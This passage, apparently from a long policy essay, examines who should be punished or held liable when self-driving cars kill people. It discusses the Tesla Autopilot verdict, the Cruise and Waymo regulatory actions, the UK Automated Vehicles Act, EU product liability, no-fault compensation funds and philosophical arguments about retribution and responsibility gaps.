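The law would then give the responsible person duties, such as supervising the system properly, and make it a crime to neglect them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves in this direction by creating offences for managers. Investigators would know from the start whose job it was to prevent the harm, which should make it harder for people in a large company to blame one another.

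But this design does not close Danaher's retribution gap. If the responsible person had carried out every duty, there would be no crime, and the parents of the dead students would still see nobody convicted. Abbott and Sarch therefore consider a bolder version in which the responsible person would be guilty whenever the system caused serious harm of this kind, however careful that person had been. They have serious reservations about it and would use it only as a last resort for unusually dangerous activities, preferably with fines rather than prison. Self-driving cars would hardly count as unusually dangerous if they are safer than the drivers they replace.

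### Whether agreeing to take the blame makes it fair

The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens have proposed that someone could accept responsibility for an autonomous machine in advance. In a bolder version, an executive might sign a public promise to answer for every death the company's cars cause, whether or not anyone was careless. This could mean punishing someone who took every precaution, but the executive would have taken the job voluntarily, knowing the risk, and would receive a high salary and the power to keep unsafe cars off the road.

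There is some precedent for naming a responsible person in advance. Abbott and Sarch note that American executives may have to vouch for certain financial filings and can be strictly liable for false statements in them. They also suggest that we may owe one another an assurance that someone is controlling especially serious risks, and a responsible person could provide that assurance. But an executive can have a filing checked before signing it, while nobody can check in advance every mistake that a learning system might make over millions of miles.

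Agreeing to a punishment also doesn't make someone deserve it. If a man volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence, we may admire him, but we don't think he committed the crime. The philosopher Stephen Kershnar suggested that whoever deploys an autonomous weapon could be held accountable for what it does. Cogley similarly objects that this person wouldn't necessarily deserve blame.

The executive's consent can still make the arrangement less unfair, but only if it is real. An executive has not freely accepted the risk if they would lose their job for refusing to sign, or if they have no power to delay a launch or take the cars off the road.

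### One death under each design

In the earlier example, a robotaxi kills a pedestrian at night even though the manufacturer took reasonable care. The company compensates the family under every design.

| Design | Defendant | What prosecutors must prove | Penalty | What the family gets besides money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish the AI system | The driving program | It failed to detect someone it could have detected and a reasonable driver would have seen | Deletion, or handing over the car | A guilty verdict and perhaps the car |
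| Executive with legal duties | Nobody in this case | The executive neglected a duty | None in this case | The results of an investigation |
| Executive liable without fault | The executive | The car caused the death | A fine | A conviction |
| Executive who volunteered | The executive | The car caused the death and the executive had agreed to answer for it | Whatever the agreement set, perhaps prison | The conviction of someone who accepted the role |

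The AI system is the least promising target for punishment, judging by Lima's survey and by Eng and Yam's experiments on how satisfying it is to punish a machine. An executive is a more plausible target, because McManus and colleagues found that people blame a technology company's executives more as human drivers become less involved. But they did not test whether people would want to punish an executive who had done everything right.

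A trial could change the public's mind in either direction. If the court heard about the company's careful testing, people might decide the executive was a scapegoat. If the law made this evidence irrelevant, people might be satisfied only because they wrongly assumed the executive had been careless. Either way, an executive who had been careful could not honestly admit fault. A fine might not satisfy anyone if the company paid it for the executive.

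Punishing executives regardless of fault could also keep safer cars off the road. In the example with 100 deaths, an executive who was criminally liable for every death the automated system caused could face 50 convictions a year. More testing might reduce this number, but the only sure way to avoid conviction would be to keep the system off the road. An executive with defined duties would have a better incentive, because fulfilling them would be a complete defence. Deleting the program would give the company little reason to be careful if it had a replacement ready, and could ruin the company if it did not.

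When a company has taken care, then, the design that gives executives the best incentives leaves the public with nobody to punish. An executive could still promise in advance to do things an innocent person can do sincerely, such as meeting the family, explaining publicly what went wrong and resigning if deaths exceeded an agreed number. Mulligan's account of satisfaction suggests this might help, since victims often want an apology or public recognition more than money. Researchers could test it by adding a version to the proposed acceptance experiment in which the executive has made this promise but cannot go to prison. If people accepted the system as readily as when the executive could go to prison, the law would not need to punish anyone who had been careful.

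## Penalties on companies, limits on licences and no-fault compensation

Courts and regulators more often act against the company behind a dangerous product than against its executives. They can fine it, restrict its licence or make it compensate victims, and some countries pay victims from a common fund without establishing who was at fault. Only some of these measures are meant to give a wrongdoer what they deserve. The others could still reduce the demand for punishment if they give victims and the public something they value as much.

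### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

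McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, and their case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. As Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) explains, their lawyers argued that Autopilot was defective because the car had not recognised the parked SUV and braked. They also argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, which encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal (2026) reports how much of the money was to go to each side:

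| | Benavides family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | Shared with Angulo | Shared with the family | $200 million |

Tesla therefore owes about $243 million. In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, people blamed the machine less when a driver had also made a mistake. The jurors thought McGee was twice as responsible as Tesla, yet ordered Tesla to pay $200 million purely as punishment. They had heard weeks of evidence about the company's conduct, while the participants in the experiments knew nothing about how careful the manufacturer had been. McGee was not on trial, so we can't tell whether the jurors would have preferred to punish him.

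The judge told the jury that it could award punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning conduct so reckless that it showed a conscious disregard for people's lives, safety or rights. This test is close to Danaher's standard for retributive blame. Punitive damages can therefore satisfy a demand for retribution against a culpable company, but they leave the retribution gap open when the company took reasonable care.

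It is also unclear how much the penalty hurts Tesla. The jurors had to choose an amount that would punish the company without destroying it financially. Tesla was worth about $1 trillion at the time, so the $200 million penalty was about 0.02% of its value, equivalent to $20 for someone with $100,000 in savings.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. They asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

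The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) defends Tesla on moral grounds, arguing that punitive damages exist to punish wrongdoing and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The trial gave people reasons to disagree. Electrek reports that Bloom later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, because the company had told the plaintiffs that crash data did not exist and a researcher had recovered it. Tesla had said it made an honest mistake.

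The practical argument is that the verdict will make cars more dangerous. The plaintiffs had wanted the car to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watch the driver with a camera, and brake for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane could cause crashes when the car reacted to something harmless. If adding one safety feature exposes a company to claims that it should have added more, the company may prefer to add none.

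This prediction comes from groups that represent potential defendants, and it rests on legal precedent and reasoning about incentives, not on data showing that companies introduced fewer new safety features. The prospect of large payments could also encourage companies to add safety features. A company that expects to pay $200 million when distracted drivers misuse its system has a good reason to install a camera that watches them.

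### What the family said, and what a settlement leaves out

After the verdict, Naibel's sister, Neima Benavides, told reporters, "We finally learned what happened that night," and added, "Justice was achieved" (Michigan Public, 2025). *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, in The Indiana Lawyer, reports that she thanked the jurors for holding the company accountable and stressed that the family had never agreed to settle.

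This is the clearest sign in any of these cases that punishing a company can satisfy somebody who lost a relative. But it is one person's statement on the day she won, before the appeal. The verdict also gave her money, a public finding that Tesla was at fault, and an explanation of the crash, so we can't tell how satisfied she would have been with the explanation and the compensation alone.

Most families never get a verdict. Carmakers can settle, as Tesla did in a case about a fatal collision with a fire truck, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026). The family receives money, but no jury condemns the company, and because settlements are usually confidential, the public may never learn what went wrong.

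Companies will have more to fear from juries when their vehicles have no human driver. Hanson Bridgett points out that, with driverless trucks, nobody at the wheel can take two-thirds of the fault. If a driverless vehicle caused the same losses as McGee's Tesla and nobody else was at fault, its maker would owe the full $129 million in compensation, about three times Tesla's share, before any punitive damages.

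### Cruise: a suspension and a prosecution

The robotaxi company Cruise lost its licence and faced a criminal charge over a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver. It called the cars an unreasonable risk to the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said the company had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but its chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other senior staff.

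In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving the federal road safety regulator a false report, which left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case. The charge was for the false report, not the injury. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case over an engineering mistake made in good faith.

The fine was tiny for a business into which General Motors had put more than $10 billion. The suspension and the loss of trust did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. We can't separate the effect of the sanctions from the effects of operating costs and competition. Still, Cruise's case shows that a sanction can help drive a product off the market even if nobody intends it to. In this case, customers could turn to another driverless service because Waymo continued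 to expand.

### California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo from driving on freeways without a human at the wheel, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban applies to both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its deployment permit (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*).

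Six days earlier, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives this incident as the reason for the ban. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes another incident the DMV cited, which happened on Interstate 280 the next day. A Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

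Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. Potter reports that Waymo had already paused its freeway trips in May over the same problem, then told the federal regulator in June about more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones on freeways. It returned to the freeways after that recall, but the DMV concluded that the earlier corrections had not worked. After the ban, Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

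The ban on Waymo's cars using freeways is almost purely preventive. Waymo can return once it proves that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar hazards, whereas a retributive penalty would last as long as the offender deserved, even if there were no further danger. The ban also covers only the roads where the problem arose, and there was no victim to avenge.

The Cruise suspension is harder to classify as prevention or punishment. The DMV told Cruise how it could apply to get its permits back, which suggests prevention. But the DMV also accused the company of misleading officials, and many people probably saw the suspension as a punishment for that. The accusation was also a preventive reason to act, since a regulator can't judge whether a car is safe if it doesn't trust the company's information.

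The brain-tumour case in Darley and colleagues' experiments suggests that people may accept a preventive measure in place of punishment if they see a robotaxi as defective rather than wicked. This is conjecture in the case of the freeway ban, because reports of the ban include no survey of public opinion.

The ban's effect on net harm is also uncertain, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. If the company's cars are safer there, the ban will cause some injuries by putting more passengers in human-driven cars, but if they are not, it may prevent some. A restriction on one type of road at least leaves the rest of the service running, unlike a suspension of the whole fleet.

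### Britain: from the driver to the company

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance who will be responsible for a self-driving car. The government can authorise a car to drive itself only if an "authorised self-driving entity" has general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. This entity must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. For journeys with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator would be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems.

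Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" while an authorised system is driving, and commits no offence through the way the car drives. They can still commit other offences during that time, such as being too drunk to drive. If the car asks them to take over, they become responsible for the driving again when the time allowed for the handover runs out. The immunity would keep prosecutors from charging a user for the system's error, which is the kind of misplaced blame that Elish describes.

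The Act's main offences for companies are giving the government false or misleading information relevant to safety and failing to provide safety information that the law requires. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years in prison, or 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

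These offences can reach people as well as companies:

- The government can require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for its safety information. That individual must consent to the role. If the company commits the offence, so does the individual, unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it.
- A senior manager is guilty if they consented to the company's offence or connived in it.

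This puts the responsible-person design into practice, but with a narrow duty. If an honest company's car kills a pedestrian, neither the company nor the nominated individual has committed an information offence. Prosecutors would have someone to charge in a case like Cruise's, but not in the earlier example of a robotaxi that kills someone at night despite its maker's reasonable care. The Act is much harsher towards people who bypass the system. Using a car with no driver, no authorised self-driving feature or no licensed operator would carry up to life in prison if the car killed someone.

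The government could also impose civil sanctions. The law firm Ashfords lists these as compliance notices, redress notices and fines, with suspension or withdrawal of permission for severe or repeated violations. Under the Act, the government can suspend a car's authorisation after a single traffic offence by that car.

Most of this is not yet in force. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a permit scheme for driverless taxi and bus services took effect in May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "autonomous" to market a car to British consumers unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. This rule applies before anyone is hurt by the kind of exaggeration that the Benavides lawyers complained about. CMS, another law firm, expects the full system to be in place in the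 second half of 2027.

The Act sets something like an official acceptance threshold. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and must make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, which is above that of the average driver. When an earlier government consulted on this standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics now think it is too low and might reduce public acceptance, while others warn that a stricter standard would delay cars that could save lives.

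### California and the European Union

California has a more modest way to hold companies to account for small offences. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets an officer give the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The company must report the notice to the DMV, which can use it when deciding whether to investigate or restrict the company's permit.

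The notice creates a record of the fleet's violations and is not a traffic fine, so its purpose is mainly preventive. It may also have some value as condemnation, since an officer can now record the violation against the company instead of letting the car drive away. But a notice about an illegal turn is very different from a response to a death.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. The new directive explicitly classes software, including AI, as a product.

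The directive imposes a form of strict liability, but victims must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This can be difficult with a system that even its engineers can't fully explain, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right. In a dispute like Benavides, a company that failed to hand over crash data could therefore lose the argument about the defect.

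A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. If judges looked to public opinion, they might find a robotaxi that halved deaths defective whenever it killed someone, because the people Liu and colleagues surveyed wanted a much larger reduction. But what people are entitled to expect is a legal question, and judges may decide that nobody is entitled to a car that never crashes.

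The directive does not provide for punitive damages. A family could receive full compensation without anyone finding that the company had behaved badly, so the directive does little for people who want a wrongdoer condemned.

### Paying without asking who was at fault

Under a no-fault scheme, injured people don't even have to prove that the product was defective. New Zealand's accident scheme has worked this way since 1974. It pays for treatment, replaces part of an injured person's earnings and supports the dependants of people who die, whatever caused the accident. In exchange, people generally can't sue for compensation for injuries it covers. Motorists help fund it through levies on fuel and vehicle registration.

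The scheme still allows punishment. Police can prosecute a dangerous driver, and victims can sue for punitive damages if the defendant harmed them deliberately or knowingly took an unreasonable risk. New Zealand thus separates compensation from punishment, whereas the Benavides jury combined them. Every victim gets compensation, but only people who deserve punishment on roughly Danaher's standard can be punished.

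If the region in the example had such a scheme, the families of all 100 people killed by human drivers would be eligible for payment, and 40 would also see a driver convicted. After automation, 50 families would be eligible and none would see a conviction. The payment to each family would not depend on whether a person or a machine was driving. New Zealand would therefore be a good place to study whether bereaved families miss the prosecution itself, because differences in compensation could not explain their answers.

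Complaints from injured patients in New Zealand give some evidence of what they want besides money. *Accountability sought by patients following adverse events from medical care* (Bismark and colleagues, 2006) examined complaints to the official who handles patients' grievances. About half of the complainants wanted changes to protect future patients, and many wanted an explanation or an apology. Only about one in eight wanted someone punished, a small share given that these people were upset enough to complain. But the complaints show what people wanted, not how satisfied they were afterwards, and a medical error may provoke less anger than being hit by a stranger's car.

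The scheme's administrators also survey claimants, but mainly about the service they received. A claimant can be pleased with how quickly a payment arrived and still feel that justice has not been done, so good service scores would not be evidence that no-fault compensation reduces the desire for retribution.

The American vaccine-injury programme is more closely connected to the supply of safer products. In the 1980s, lawsuits over vaccines led several manufacturers to stop making them. Participants in Baron and Ritov's vaccine-penalty experiment had ignored the same danger. Congress responded to the lawsuits by creating a compensation fund, which began accepting claims in 1988. The money comes from a tax on vaccines of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against.

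Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If their injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise they have to prove that it did, and such disputes can take years. The programme limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000 and pays the same amount for a death. People must normally apply to it before suing a manufacturer.

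Manufacturers stayed in the market after the programme began, which suggests that a fund can protect the supply of a useful product. We can't measure the effect exactly because we can't observe what would have happened in the United States without the fund. The programme's regular statistics cover claims, decisions and payments, but not whether families felt that anyone had answered for the injury. Mulligan's imaginary charity pays accident victims but leaves them frustrated, and families paid by the fund might feel the same.

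A fund for driverless cars would be easier to run in one respect, because the cars record what happens, so the cause of a crash would seldom be in doubt. It would also be affordable. At about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 100 deaths a year correspond to roughly 8 billion miles of driving. If the automated system caused 50 deaths over the same distance and each family received $10 million, the total would be $500 million, or about 6 cents a mile.

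A flat levy would weaken deterrence, because a careless company would pay no more per mile than a careful one. Regulators could avoid this by charging each company according to its crash record. A company that halved the deaths in its crashes would then halve its levy, without anyone having to prove that it had been careless.

### Explanations and apologies

Victims can receive an explanation without a trial. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes to establish their probable cause and recommend improvements, without assigning blame or liability. Britain's Act also provides for independent investigation. Such investigations could meet much of Sparrow's demand that relatives learn the reasons for a death. The Benavides family waited six years for an explanation, and needed a data expert to recover evidence that Tesla had denied having.

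An independent investigation can also correct the public's first guess about who was to blame. The Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Texas had blamed the car's software, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding strengthened the case against the driver, but an investigation of another crash might clear an employee whom everyone had blamed, or reveal that a company had ignored a warning. An explanation can therefore increase the demand for punishment as well as reduce it.

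The experimental evidence on apologies is better. Robbennolt (2003), in *Apologies and Legal Settlement*, asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had hit and injured them while they were walking, and had then offered to settle. Without an apology, 52% were inclined to accept the offer, compared with 73% when the cyclist apologised and accepted responsibility, and 35% when the cyclist only expressed sympathy.

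This is awkward for a company that took reasonable care and so can't honestly admit fault. If people hear its apology as only sympathy, the apology may not help and might even make them less willing to settle. The company might do better to accept responsibility for the consequences, explain the error in detail and promise specific changes. That is a guess, because Robbennolt's cyclist was a person who could be at fault, and nobody died in the experiment's scenario.

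The University of Michigan's health system began to tell patients about medical errors, apologise for them and offer compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. Claims may have fallen because patients were more satisfied, or because some received money without having to make a claim. The hospitals could also name the doctor or nurse involved, whereas a robotaxi company whose software failed would have no such person to name.

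### The designs compared

The table includes the designs that punish the AI system or a named individual. In the satisfaction column, "measured" means that researchers collected data on what people felt, wanted or would accept, and "conjecture" means that the design's effect on satisfaction is a guess from other evidence.

| Design | Target | Proof required | What victims receive | Evidence on satisfaction | Effect on the supply of safer products |
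|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing the AI system | The program | It missed something a reasonable driver would have noticed | A verdict, and perhaps the machine | Measured: less satisfying than punishing a human, but not in every study | Severe if no replacement is ready |
| Named executive with duties | An individual | Neglect of a duty | A conviction, if there was neglect | Conjecture | Probably small |
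| Named executive liable without fault | An individual | The system caused the death | A conviction | Conjecture | Could keep the system off the market |
| Punitive damages | The company | In Florida, gross negligence or worse | Money and public condemnation | One relative's statement, not a measurement | Disputed |
| Offences over safety information | The company and its managers | False or missing safety information | A conviction, if there was a cover-up | Conjecture | Probably small for honest companies |
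| Licence restriction | The company's fleet | A risk to the public | Protection for others, but no money | Conjecture | Removes the product while it lasts |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the damage | Compensation | Conjecture | Raises costs, and rewards safer design |
| No-fault fund | Nobody | The accident caused the injury | Compensation | Measured: what New Zealand patients asked for, not how they felt afterwards | Probably helped to keep vaccine makers in business |
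| Independent investigation | Nobody | None, as it is an inquiry | An explanation | Measured: many New Zealand patients wanted one | Probably helpful, if companies learn from it |
| Apology and disclosure | Nobody | None, as it is voluntary | An apology and an explanation | Measured: more willingness to settle in an imagined accident | Probably small |

The measured evidence comes from medical complaints, a hypothetical bicycle accident and experiments on punishing machines, not from families of people killed by driverless cars. It suggests that many injured people care more about explanation and prevention than about punishment, at least when nobody meant to hurt them. But the designs with the best evidence don't single anyone out for punishment, so they would disappoint people who want a particular person or company to suffer.

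A country can combine several designs. After the robotaxi killed the pedestrian at night, a fund could pay the family within weeks while independent investigators examined the car's records. The regulator could keep the fleet off similar roads until engineers had corrected the fault. Prosecutors would act only if the investigators found that someone had hidden or ignored a danger. In this case the investigators would find that the company had taken reasonable care, and the family would hear in public why nobody would face trial.

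People might react differently to that finding than to a company's own assurance that it did nothing wrong. The proposed acceptance experiment could test this by dividing participants in the version with nobody to punish into two groups. One group would read only that the law imposes no penalty, while the other would also read that independent investigators had published their reasons for blaming nobody. If the second group accepted the system as readily as participants in the version where an executive could be sent to prison, an explanation would have been enough to win that acceptance without punishment.

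## Whether policy should give way to the demand for retribution

Suppose the proposed experiment found that people are less willing to accept a safer system when the law punishes nobody for the deaths it causes. Lawmakers could give courts someone to punish, offer explanations and compensation instead, or try to change how people feel. The choice depends partly on whether the wish to punish is evidence of what is right. If it isn't, lawmakers still have to deal with it, but only as a fact about the public, like a fear of flying.

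### Whether anybody deserves punishment

Retributivists such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and that punishing them is good even if nobody benefits. On this view, the 40 convictions a year in the example with 100 deaths have value, and the public is right to care about them.

But a retributivist has no reason to want a careful company punished, and a strong reason to object if a court punishes it. The 40 convictions aren't a reason to keep human drivers either, because they are valuable as a response to 40 wrongs that automation would prevent. A lock that stops a car from starting when the driver is drunk also reduces convictions, and it would be strange to object to it for that reason. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, similarly finds it odd to want more blameworthiness in the world just so people can satisfy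 their desire to blame.

Retributivists can still insist that culpable people must not escape punishment just because a machine was involved. Königs agrees that they should not escape blame. Danaher requires gross negligence or worse for retributive blame, but Königs thinks ordinary negligence is also blameworthy. Sending out a self-driving vehicle without trying to foresee or reduce the risks would be ordinary negligence. If Königs is right, someone may be to blame for more of the 50 deaths caused by the automated system.

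### Whether the law would lose respect

Darley and the legal scholar Paul Robinson, who both worked on the embezzlement experiments, have a more practical argument for following public ideas of desert. They think most people obey the criminal law more because they trust it as a guide to right and wrong than because they fear prison. If courts keep acquitting people the community thinks are guilty, or convicting people it thinks are innocent, that trust weakens, and people become less willing to report crimes, give evidence, or obey rules whose purpose they can't see. So even a lawmaker who cares only about reducing crime has a reason to punish people roughly as the public thinks they deserve.

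This argument depends on what people believe about guilt, so it could apply even when nobody did wrong. If the public wrongly thinks a careful company is guilty, not punishing it could damage the law's reputation. But convicting an executive whom people later saw as a scapegoat would also damage that reputation. And the law already punishes nobody for 60 of the 100 deaths that human drivers cause, apparently without losing the public's respect.

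Robinson and Darley's argument therefore gives lawmakers a good reason to find out whether anyone was at fault and publish the answer, but much less reason to punish people who were not at fault. The argument is also about obedience to the law, not acceptance of machines. For example, someone who thinks the courts are too soft on robotaxi companies might lose respect for the courts but keep taking robotaxis.

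### The case for distrusting the wish to punish

Kraaijeveld's reply to Danaher, published in 2020, is that the wish to punish is poor evidence that anyone should be punished. It builds on work by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman and goes roughly as follows:

1. When people hear that a robot has harmed someone, they feel that somebody should suffer for it, whether or not this would do any good.
2. This feeling comes from emotions such as anger, which make punishment seem right in itself.
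3. Humans evolved this kind of anger because punishing had useful results, such as deterring attacks and keeping people cooperative.
4. We would therefore have the feeling whether or not punishment had any value apart from its results.
5. So the feeling is not evidence that punishment has such value, and it can't justify retribution when nobody is to blame.

The desire for retribution is no evidence that retribution is justified, just as a fuel gauge stuck on "full" is no evidence that the tank is full. The tank may still be full, and Kraaijeveld likewise allows that some other argument might justify retribution. But we could then use that argument to decide whom to punish, without relying on the desire.

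Kraaijeveld adds that acting on the feeling is likely to hurt the wrong people. The vans that people attacked in Arizona after the Uber crash belonged to a different company, Waymo. He therefore thinks people have a duty to manage their retributive feelings, much as they should manage unconscious prejudices. We can't simply decide not to have such feelings, but we can train ourselves not to act on them. One method is to rehearse a plan until it becomes automatic: if I hear that a robot has harmed someone and I can't find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is not the right response.

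If this argument works, it also applies to punishing humans, since anger at a drunk driver evolved in the same way. Kraaijeveld accepts this. We would still have reason to punish drunk drivers, because punishment deters others and keeps dangerous people off the road. But those benefits depend on humans driving, so anyone who accepts Kraaijeveld's argument has even less reason to keep human drivers for the sake of convicting some of them. Committed retributivists will probably conclude instead that one of the five steps is wrong, because they are surer that a murderer deserves punishment than they are of any theory about how anger evolved.

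The argument may also undermine our concern for other people's lives. Evolution shaped that concern too, so perhaps we should distrust the feeling that it matters to save 50 lives. Kraaijeveld could reply that anger evolved because of the results of punishment, yet makes us believe that punishment is right whatever its results. Concern for people's lives is a concern about results, so it has no such mismatch. This reply only partly works, because evolution favoured that concern for helping our ancestors to reproduce, which doesn't show that lives are valuable.

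A policy of managing retributive feelings would be hard to put into practice. A government can't make voters rehearse a sentence, and it would be cruel to ask a grieving family to do so for the sake of a company's product. But a government can influence what people hear about a crash, which may matter as much as the emphasis did in the burglary experiments. If a regulator published the steps taken to prevent another crash alongside its account of each death, and did not hide the company's mistakes, voters might be less angry.

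### Whether a responsibility gap is a serious problem

Königs doubts that responsibility gaps matter much even if they exist. People worry that companies will stop taking care if nobody is responsible for what their machines do. But a company that stopped taking care would be to blame for the resulting harm, so there would be no gap. The remaining problem is the public's frustrated desire to blame someone, which Königs thinks is too minor to justify so much concern. He opposes catering to retributive desires, though he notes that punishing careless companies to deter others might satisfy some of those desires anyway.

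Sparrow argued that we fail to respect the people a machine kills if nobody can answer for their deaths. Königs replies that saving even one life is more important than sending a message of respect, which we could also send with a monument or a minute's silence. Königs adds that the best way to show respect for people's lives is to avoid killing them. Convention also partly determines what counts as disrespectful, and Königs thinks we should change a convention that stands in the way of saving lives.

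Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it is incoherent to accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem. Champagne argues that something that bothers nobody cannot be a calamity, and that if being able to hold people responsible is good, being unable to must be bad. Champagne also thinks Königs expects the impossible of engineers, who can't foresee or limit what a truly autonomous robot will do. Society should therefore act before the robot is released, either by not releasing it or by making the people who release it answer for whatever happens.

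Even if Champagne is right about the meaning of the words, that doesn't show how bad a responsibility gap is. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, points out that a gap could be bad in one respect without being bad overall. A gap could be a real problem and still matter much less than 50 deaths a year. Champagne is also writing about robots with something like free will, which he says nobody has built yet. Robotaxi companies can test, monitor and correct their cars, so investigators can ask whether the companies did so carefully.

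Königs admits that it is hard to say how much care is enough with a new and unpredictable technology, and that we will sometimes blame people too much or too little. This difficulty is a gap in our knowledge rather than an absence of responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the whole concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and proposes two narrower concepts instead, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating a lack of knowledge from a lack of guilt is useful for policy, because an investigation can reduce our lack of knowledge but can only confirm a lack of guilt.

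### When it is a relief that nobody is responsible

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and every option leaves something wrong. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, may have an excellent reason for saving the younger one, but the older one still dies.

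Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, they let someone else decide, or they decide themselves and live with the consequences. Letting another person decide often just moves the distress to them. Facebook's users avoid seeing traumatic material because the company pays moderators to look at it, and the moderators suffer instead. A machine can make the choice without suffering. But this relieves nobody if we search for a human to blame for what the machine chose, so we have to accept that no one will be blamed.

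The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people can't get rid of responsibility by delegating. If hospital managers let a program divide their budget, they are as responsible for the outcome as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that it can be right to delegate a decision even if the outcome is bad, and that it was often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice anyway. He accepts that companies could call an ordinary decision tragic to avoid blame. To prevent this, he wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is tragic before they hand it to a machine. Jotwell's review of the paper notes that Danaher focuses more on moral responsibility than legal liability, and a company could still owe compensation for a choice that nobody deserves blame for.

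Danaher's argument covers few robotaxi deaths because it concerns tragic choices, such as which of two people a car should hit, rather than errors, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow. Automating all driving could bring a more common kind of relief, though, because nobody would have to live with having killed someone while driving. Many of the 60 deaths with no driver to punish result from ordinary mistakes, and the drivers who survive have to live with that.

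The decision to allow the automated system is itself somewhat tragic, because some of the 50 people it kills would have lived if the region had kept human drivers. A regulator can't leave that decision to a machine, and should be ready to defend it to the families of those people.

### What victims are owed

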